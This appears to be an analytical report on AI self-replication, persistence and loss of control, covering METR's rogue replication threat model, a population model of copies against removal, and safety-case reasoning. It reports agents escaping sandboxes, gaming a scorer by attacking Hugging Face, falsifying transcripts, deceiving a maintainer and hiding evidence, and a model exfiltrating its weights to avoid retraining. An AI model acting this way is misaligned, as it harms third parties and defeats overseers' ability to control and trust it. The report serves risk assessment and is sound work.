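Suppose an agent copies itself onto a company's server, and staff find the copy the next morning and delete it. The company has had a security incident, but people are back in control. If the copies instead keep running after the company, the developer and the police have all tried to remove them, then nobody can shut the system down, and people have lost control of it. Both cases can begin with the same act of copying, and they differ in whether the copies survive attempts to remove them. The ability to persist therefore bears more directly on loss of control than the ability to obtain compute does.

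Removal also has to be nearly complete. An agent that can copy itself needs only one surviving copy to start again, so deleting 99 out of 100 copies may only delay its spread. But a population that can't replace its losses will disappear even if nobody finds the last copy. The argument from persistence to loss of control therefore depends on whether copying is faster than removal, and a test of copying doesn't measure removal.

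### Incidents and lasting losses

How much persistence matters depends on how loss of control is defined. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication among the possible sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is stricter. In its loss of control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A copy that staff can delete in an afternoon doesn't meet that condition, even if replicating took considerable skill.

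The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold. According to a news report on the website of Ted Lieu's office, it would apply when a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Under that wording, one such action is enough, even if somebody stops it within a minute. A broad trigger makes sense for a government that wants to intervene early. But the bill would let officials order AI firms to shut down their models, which works only while a firm is running the model. Such an order wouldn't stop a copy on a stranger's server, which is the case where persistence matters.

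*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by severity and persistence instead of drawing a single dividing line. "Deviations" are neither severe nor persistent enough to matter nationally. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment is possible, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. On this scale, a replicating AI that did great damage before governments cleared it from the internet would be a bounded case. A population of replicating AIs that nobody could ever remove would still not be a strict case if it did little harm.

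This grading is more useful than a binary choice between "incident" and "loss of control" because a copy can last for a day, a season or ten years. It also separates how long copies last from how long the effects of an event last, which people easily confuse. The effects can continue long after the last copy is gone.

The events of 2026 were mostly at the milder end. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of agents that acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had approved. A United Nations scientific panel treated the largest of these cases as an early warning of loss of control, which seems about right, since it fell short of actual loss of control. In 13 of the 22 incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped. Bouke calls this behaviour persistent, meaning that the agent repeatedly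 attempted a task, not that copies of it survived deletion.

In 20 of the 22 cases, the surrounding system also let the forbidden action take effect. That is mildly encouraging, because an operator can tighten a weak boundary on its own machines, though it doesn't have the same control over other people's machines.

### METR's rogue replication threat model

In 2024 METR, which grew out of the team behind the 2023 replication trials, set out a threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about) called rogue replication. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarised the threat as AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, maintain those resources, and evade attempts to shut them down. The last two abilities are part of persistence, and only the first corresponds to the stage at which models scored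 best in 2025.

METR treats rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low overall if AI systems can do neither, but it says there may be other routes, such as sabotage inside an AI company.

Evading shutdown is thus part of METR's threat model from the start, and later work has drawn on the model to argue that shutdown might fail. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites METR for the possibility that systems could adapt to shutdown attempts. It argues that stopping a catastrophically dangerous system of this kind could be "extraordinarily difficult" if it got loose. To show how far governments might have to go, it mentions a report from the research organisation RAND that examines using high-altitude electromagnetic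 pulses to disable electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet. Either would do enormous damage to the people it was meant to protect. A population that only such measures could remove would easily meet the "extremely costly" condition, though RAND's study of them is not evidence that they would be needed.

Shutting down AI agents that replicate themselves is difficult partly for organisational reasons. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a self-sustaining population that outlasts its first member's task. The copies might run on many organisations' networks, and no one party has the authority to shut them all down. An organisation could believe it had retired an agent while copies kept taking actions that outsiders would still trace back to the organisation. Air and colleagues, like Zhou and Freeman, therefore warn that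 no single switch would stop such a population.

If an AI can copy itself reliably, shutting down any one server won't stop it. Whether shutting down servers in general can stop it depends on how quickly people can find and clear them compared with how quickly the copies spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also cites METR's 2024 work, argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective and the loss of control could be permanent. Reliable replication alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because the copies would also have to spread faster than people could clear them.

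METR's judgements about current systems have rested largely on persistence. In November 2025 it thought OpenAI's agents were unlikely to become capable of rogue replication within six months, because evading police and fraud investigators would require them to be reliable at much more complex operations than those they were then failing at, and because agents tended to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. METR also made a deliberately high projection of the length of task OpenAI's models could complete by April 2026, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes of skilled human work. It considered anything below 20 hours too little for catastrophic risk by either route. One of its examples of a task longer than 20 hours was setting up a system for running a language model that keeps working when hardware fails, which is fairly close to the simplest kind of persistence.

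METR's figure for November 2026 was up to 27 hours, so that reassurance no longer holds. This doesn't show that rogue replication is now likely, because METR never said that 20 hours would be enough, and the newer figure comes from a different and harder set of tasks.

METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the same distinction inside AI companies. It asks whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the ability to make it last because they could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

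Inside a company, the defenders own every machine and can switch them all off, which makes persistence harder for the agents than on the open internet. But an agent that has never left the company has not yet had to find its own compute. So we can't readily infer from the result whether rogue replication would be easier or harder.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control scenario. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so. Persistence is one of these capabilities, as are hiding from oversight and carrying out long plans without help. Opportunity depends on what the system can access. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure, unlike a customer service chatbot, can create new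 computing resources.

They judged in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and posed no immediate risk of it. They described the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence as large. One reason is that a system would have to combine several capabilities in sequence over a long time in real environments, whereas the laboratory examples mostly showed one behaviour at a time and usually ended in a basic failure.

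Experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think loss of control is implausible, either because AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The monitoring argument is partly about persistence, since it assumes that people will find and stop a misbehaving system soon enough. Someone who accepts this argument may also expect models to become excellent at copying themselves, so a better score on a copying test shouldn't change their mind much.

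The assessment predates the Palisade trials of May 2026 and Anthropic's home-device study of October 2026, and its statements about copying would probably need revision in light of them. Its claim of a large gap in persistence still stands, mostly because neither study tested it.

### When a population of copies grows

Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. Crawley and Tanaka, at Harvard University and NTT Research, address part of this gap with a mathematical model borrowed from ecology. They count a population in units, where a unit is an active AI system that can help add more units. Copying an AI system's weights to a disk or taking over a machine therefore doesn't add a unit until it results in such a system. A new unit doesn't have to be a copy, because an AI system already running somewhere could join the population.

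In the simplest version, each unit works alone. Time passes in periods, each as long as an average attempt to add units, and four quantities describe what happens:

- *N* is the number of units;
- *q* is the chance that one unit's attempt succeeds;
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of units that a success adds;
- *μ* (mu) is the fraction of existing units lost in one period, for any reason.

In one period the population gains *κqN* units on average and loses *μN*. It grows if the gains exceed the losses, and since *N* appears on both sides, it cancels:

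*κq* > *μ*, or *q* > *μ* / *κ*

Take 100 units and suppose that each success adds two more. If the population loses 20% of its units per period, it has to replace 20, and ten successes in 100 attempts are enough to do that. The break-even success rate is

0.20 / 2 = 10%

If people find and remove the copies more quickly, so that 60% disappear per period, the population has to replace 60 units and needs 30 successes:

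0.60 / 2 = 30%

The agents in these two examples could be equally good at copying themselves. Persistence affects the model only through *μ*, and tripling the losses triples the success rate that the population needs. The table shows the model's predictions for a population that starts with 100 units, succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and again adds two units per success.

| Units lost per period | Success rate needed | Change per period at 20% success | Units after ten periods |
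|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20 gained for every 100 | About 739 |
| 40% | 20% | None | 100 |
| 60% | 30% | 20 lost for every 100 | About 14 |

The last column uses the model's formula for continuous growth, which multiplies the starting population by e^((*κq* − *μ*)*n*) to give its size after *n* periods. The populations have identical copying ability, but one has grown sevenfold while another has nearly died out.

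The condition may be easier to understand in terms of lifetimes. If a population loses a fraction *μ* of its units each period, a unit lasts 1/*μ* periods on average, which is five periods at 20% and fewer than two at 60%. Over its lifetime, a unit adds about *κq*/*μ* others. The population grows if that number is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Epidemiologists apply the same test to the number of people each patient infects. On average, each unit adds two others in the table's first row and about two-thirds of one in the last row.

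These are averages, so chance matters a great deal while there are few copies. The first copy may disappear before it replicates, even under conditions where a large population would grow. Early detection is therefore more useful than one would expect from the averages.

In this model, a copying score alone doesn't determine whether a population grows or shrinks. In the third link of Palisade's chains, 6% of attempts produced one new copy. With *κ* equal to one, a population copying at that rate would grow if it lost fewer than 6% of its units during each attempt and shrink if it lost more. The 6% is only an illustration, but without a measurement of *μ*, even a 30% success rate could mean either growth or decline.

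### Collaboration and the population threshold

When units work alone, the size of a population doesn't affect whether it grows. A thousand units with poor survival will dwindle just as ten would. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that size does matter when units work together. They assume that units can divide up a difficult task and share what they find, so their chance of success rises with their number. A small population may then fall short of the break-even rate while a larger population of identical units exceeds it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

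In one of their illustrations, a group of 16 units succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to break even. With a rather weak benefit from collaboration, the threshold comes out at

16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 units

where 0.90 is the failure rate of the group of 16, 0.80 is the failure rate at break-even, and 0.035 describes how much extra units help. Below 463 units the population declines, and above it the population grows. The result is extremely sensitive to persistence. If the losses were a quarter lower, the break-even success rate would be 15% and the same formula would give a threshold of about 82 units. If they were a quarter higher, it would be about 2,900.

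This is a reason to doubt safety tests that use only a few agents, because a developer could correctly find that 16 agents pose no risk of runaway growth and wrongly assume the same of 500. OpenAI has run roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" that isn't meant for precise predictions. The theory does not establish that any existing population is near a threshold. The OpenAI results they compare with the model cover only three group sizes for each setting, which many other curves would fit, and don't measure whether agents can add units. The threshold also depends on collaboration continuing to help as numbers rise. If communication became a bottleneck, the chance of success might level off below break-even, and no population of any size would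 grow.

Two simplifications affect the argument about persistence more directly. The model holds the loss fraction constant, but a larger population would probably attract more attention and lose members faster, as Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge. It also uses average losses, which leaves out the weaknesses that copies of one agent share. Faster losses and shared weaknesses would both make lasting growth harder than the equations imply. However, losses would slow once only the best-hidden copies were left.

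### Reasons to give persistence less weight

In the model, fast copying can make up for poor persistence. Suppose defenders remove 20% of all copies each day. If an attempt takes a day and a success adds two copies, the population needs a 10% success rate to avoid shrinking. If an attempt takes three hours, only about 2.8% of the copies are removed in that time, so a 1.4% success rate is enough. Under those defenders, a particular copy has roughly a one in 800 chance of lasting 30 days. Someone who tested single copies for a month would therefore conclude that the agent can't persist, even though the population could be growing. The argument requires only that some copy always survives.

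Persistence shouldn't be equated with the lifespan of a single copy, but it still matters because each copy has to survive long enough to make the next. Replicating quickly may also make survival harder, since frequent large transfers give defenders more to notice.

An agent can also do serious harm without persisting. One that steals private records or damages a hospital's systems has done its worst by the time anyone deletes it. In the largest incident of 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attacks did not require copies that survived removal. Persistence bears specifically on whether people can regain control. It can be the wrong measure of harm in general, since a brief attack may do much more damage than a minor intrusion that lasts. Persistence can still add to harm, because an agent that stays for months has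 more chances to do damage and more time to prepare it.

People may deliberately keep the copies running. Air and colleagues distinguish agents released on purpose, by criminals or others, from agents that replicate on their own initiative, which they say face additional barriers. A human operator can pay for servers, restart failed copies and replace the ones that defenders remove. The loss fraction then falls for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, so a low score on a persistence test offers little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues mention possible motives besides malice, including strong emotional attachment to AI systems and a belief that they should be freer of human control, though they say it is very uncertain how common such motives are or whether people who have them could direct a future system.

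If an operator can still steer or stop the agents, the case is closer to ordinary crime than to loss of control. Police can look for the operator, and an arrest may end the maintenance, but not necessarily the copies. An operator who loses interest could also leave behind a population of agents that no longer needs one. *The Closing Window* adds that if an open-weight model is small enough to run on an unmonitored group of machines, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. That would leave a source of new copies even after a successful clean-up.

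The loss fraction can change even if the model doesn't, because it also depends on how well defenders can find and remove copies, and defenders are improving too and will have AI tools of their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes tools that favour defenders and faster repair of software flaws among its research priorities. It also makes society's resilience to AI failures a separate main area, on the grounds that recent incidents show prevention isn't enough.

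In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) is unconvinced that defensive AI will counter rogue AI, and argues that this hope "came up short" when the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The incident is fair evidence that defences didn't prevent an attack by a large group of agents, but weak evidence about whether such agents can be removed. The agents coordinated through a message board on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI could presumably shut down, and nobody had to search for copies across other people's networks.

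Removal alone cannot always stop growth. If defenders remove everything that was there at the start of a period, a loss fraction of 100%, the break-even rate with two units per success is 50%. Agents that succeed more often than that would still grow unless defenders acted faster than the agents could complete an attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 was already well above that rate against Palisade's deliberately weak targets. Defenders would therefore also have to make attempts fail more often, by repairing the flaws that let agents in, and leave fewer suitable machines available to each successful agent. Those measures affect *q* and *κ*, and they help even when nobody can find the existing copies.

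## How the results enter safety thresholds and risk assessments

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model without knowing how quickly anyone could remove its copies. The decision is simpler if the model can't replicate at all. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and the AI Security Institute designed RepliBench partly to provide evidence for safety cases which argue that a model can't replicate. Such an argument doesn't depend on what the model tends to do or how well the safeguards work.

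### The inference from inability

The AI Security Institute infers that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", because all four capabilities are necessary in its fault tree.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves a model has at least the capability the task requires, but that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

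An invented example shows how differently a fail and a pass should be treated. Take 100 models, of which 20 could replicate in the real world and 80 could not. Suppose that 60 of the 80 fail a necessary task, and the other 20 pass everything but would make mistakes when combining the steps. If the test is good, perhaps only one of the 20 capable models fails it. The chance that a failing model can replicate is then

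1 / (1 + 60) ≈ 2%

while for a model that passes everything it is

19 / (19 + 20) ≈ 49%

Failing is strong evidence here, and passing leaves the matter open.

The inference works only if "can't" means something close to "never." The top score for copying onto new machines in late 2025 was 46%, which doesn't show inability, especially if an agent can try again. The argument therefore needs a particular task that replication requires and that the model practically always fails, rather than an average score. The only complete failure named in the institute's 2025 announcement is the identity check, which an agent may be able to bypass. Even ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence of inability, since they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit).

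### How the inference can fail

*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes evaluation as assessing the ways an AI system could cause harm and then designing proxy tasks, which are simpler versions of the real tasks. Testers may miss one of these ways, and a model may fail the proxy task even though it could do the real one.

One of the incidents of 2026 involved an unexpected route. Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, needed a phone number to open an account, and tried and failed to find money for one. According to Anthropic, it then found a way to do without the number. A test of whether the model could pay for a phone number would have recorded a failure, even though that failure did not stop the model.

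Cooperation between agents is another possible route. RepliBench tests what one agent can do, but in the Hugging Face incident, agents working together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

A model can also fail because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers didn't get its best performance out of it. Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect, but a more ordinary cause is the limit most tests place on how much computing an agent can use. The AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that raising these limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a test that stopped after two hours could easily have missed the behaviour.

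The real task may also be easier than the test, although RepliBench's simplifications mostly make the test easier. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. A carefully built test environment contains mistakes like these only if the testers add them.

All of these problems make capable models fail. If they caused ten of the 20 capable models in the example to fail, instead of one, a failing model would have a 10 in 70 chance of being able to replicate, or about 14%. Failure would still be some evidence that a model can't replicate, but probably not enough to justify releasing it if the harm could be severe.

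### What rests on the late stages

A safety case based on inability is strongest when a model fails at several stages, because the argument survives a mistake about one of them. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in each of four separate findings that a model can't do something necessary. The model can replicate only if all four findings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is at most

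0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or about one in 600. Once the model passes two of the stages, only two findings remain and the limit rises to 4%. With one finding left it is 20%. The reviewer's confidence in each remaining finding hasn't changed, but the argument has lost most of its strength.

The calculation generously assumes that the four findings are independent, though a tight limit on computing could make them all wrong at once. It still roughly describes what has happened to the case for inability. By late 2025, models did well at obtaining compute and weights, so the case depended on copying and persistence. In Palisade's 2026 trials, the best closed model copied an open model onto an easy target in 81% of runs. Copying may still be a real obstacle on defended machines, but for current models much of the case now has to rest on persistence, where the tests are weakest.

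### Replication as a company threshold

AI companies' safety policies state what the companies will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which a model could reach without Anthropic having to apply ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category. Air and colleagues interpret this to mean that replication no longer decides whether OpenAI can release a model.

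There is a reasonable case for these changes, although the timing looks bad because models were getting much better at the component tasks. Air and colleagues don't give the companies' reasons. Copying is not a harm in itself, and some of the skills that would make a replicating AI dangerous can still trigger safeguards under another risk category. OpenAI, for example, applies extra monitoring to its Astra models because they may have critical cyber capabilities. A threshold also needs a test that can detect when a model has crossed it, and no public test does this well for persistence.

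Keeping replication as a checkpoint that obliges a company to investigate further seems a better compromise than dropping it, at least until somebody can measure the late stages of replication properly. A threshold for hacking doesn't cover an agent that rents its machines, and it wouldn't detect that an agent had become better at keeping its copies alive. The lack of a good persistence test is a reason to build one, and a company with no replication threshold has less reason to do so.

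Even a strict threshold binds only the company that adopts it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If replication skills follow the same pattern, anyone could download an equally capable model perhaps half a year after a closed model crosses a threshold.

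Test results can also enter a broader risk assessment, which considers what a model can do, what it tends to do and who is watching it. METR piloted this approach in its study of rogue deployments inside four companies, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Events at one of those companies soon provided evidence about its agents' behaviour and its monitoring.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

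In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

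The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those (58%) joined an attack on a real company. Some of the others recognised that the attack was wrong and declined. At least one agent that had stopped for this reason started again when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

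The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. METR describes many of them as impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents had quickly worked out the flags without doing the intended work, but they believed the scorer would detect this, although it didn't check for it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to survive or escape.

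An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the agents' message board. Agents had created a new one by 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

The message board returned because OpenAI had restarted its evaluations and newly launched agents found a similar solution to a similar problem. This wasn't persistence, since no agent had to survive the clean-up. The closest thing to persistence was the agents' access to other people's machines. They kept and extended their access to Hugging Face for several days, longer than any public replication test has run, though for much of that time nobody was yet trying to remove them.

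METR's account is the more independent of the two, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts. The agents under investigation had also successfully falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although only on a small scale. Such tampering is a problem for capability tests too, because testers use transcripts to decide what a model did and why it failed.

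### The AI Security Institute's own test

The AI Security Institute's incident began less than a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the circumstances differed. The institute's agents already had internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

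| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between the first two models is probably real, but the samples are small. The 95% intervals run from about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and from about 1% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These intervals also assume that the runs were independent. They weren't entirely, because one agent left public offers to work with others and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

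In the most serious run, the agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer and, when challenged, changed its earlier messages to look harmless. Configuration errors in some prompts partly explain the behaviour, because they led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert.

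Agents may have thought that the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this for the institute by simulating the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

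That seems right, and Anthropic eventually came to a similar view. In July it disclosed three incidents of its own, in which a set-up mistake had connected agents to the real internet during cyber tests, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic first described the three as closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

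Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. This is reassuring only about those incidents, not the model in general, because Mythos 5 did both in the institute's test.

### What the incidents show about propensity

Specialists disagree about what to call this behaviour. Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds it more worrying that models from several developers chose unauthorised routes, even though the companies have a strong commercial interest in preventing this.

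Mitchell is right about the setting. All of the agents had orders to attack something, and the testers had removed protections that ordinary users' models have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software in the same kind of test could reduce how often a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But the orders were to attack particular practice targets, which doesn't explain deceiving a volunteer or breaking into an unrelated company. The incidents are good evidence that some models, given a hard enough task and enough time, tend to go beyond what anyone authorised.

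The strength of the tendency varies greatly between models. In a simulated version of Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Newer models don't always show a lower rate, however. The AI Security Institute reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

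Evidence that agents tend to overstep does not establish that they tend to replicate. The incidents included some of what replication requires, but nobody reported an agent starting a copy of itself.

| Part of replication | OpenAI's agents | AI Security Institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | None reported | None reported |
| Obtaining compute | Control of other organisations' machines | Tried to get other people to run its code |
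| Copying onto new machines | None reported | None reported |
| Keeping access | Several days on outside systems | Left accounts that later agents used |

OpenAI's agents had access to many machines and apparently didn't use them to replicate. This is only weak evidence against a spontaneous drive to replicate, because a copy would have done little to help with the scorer and the agents already had hundreds of collaborators. Their behaviour gives no reason to think that a lack of permission would have stopped them all if a copy had been useful for the task.

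The direct evidence on replication comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then moved its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. Air and colleagues also note that the AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to the end of 2025. One number can't summarise a propensity that varies this much with circumstances, so a risk assessment has to consider the conditions in which a model will work.

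### Changes after the incidents

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic added a pre-release test with no legitimate solution to see whether a model stops or looks for an illegitimate one.

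OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, it also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These rules apply according to a model's general ability, whether or not it can replicate. That is sensible, since the July agents did considerable damage without replicating, but it makes the companies more dependent on monitoring.

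How well monitoring would have worked is uncertain. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents, live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that reviewed a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they also treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.
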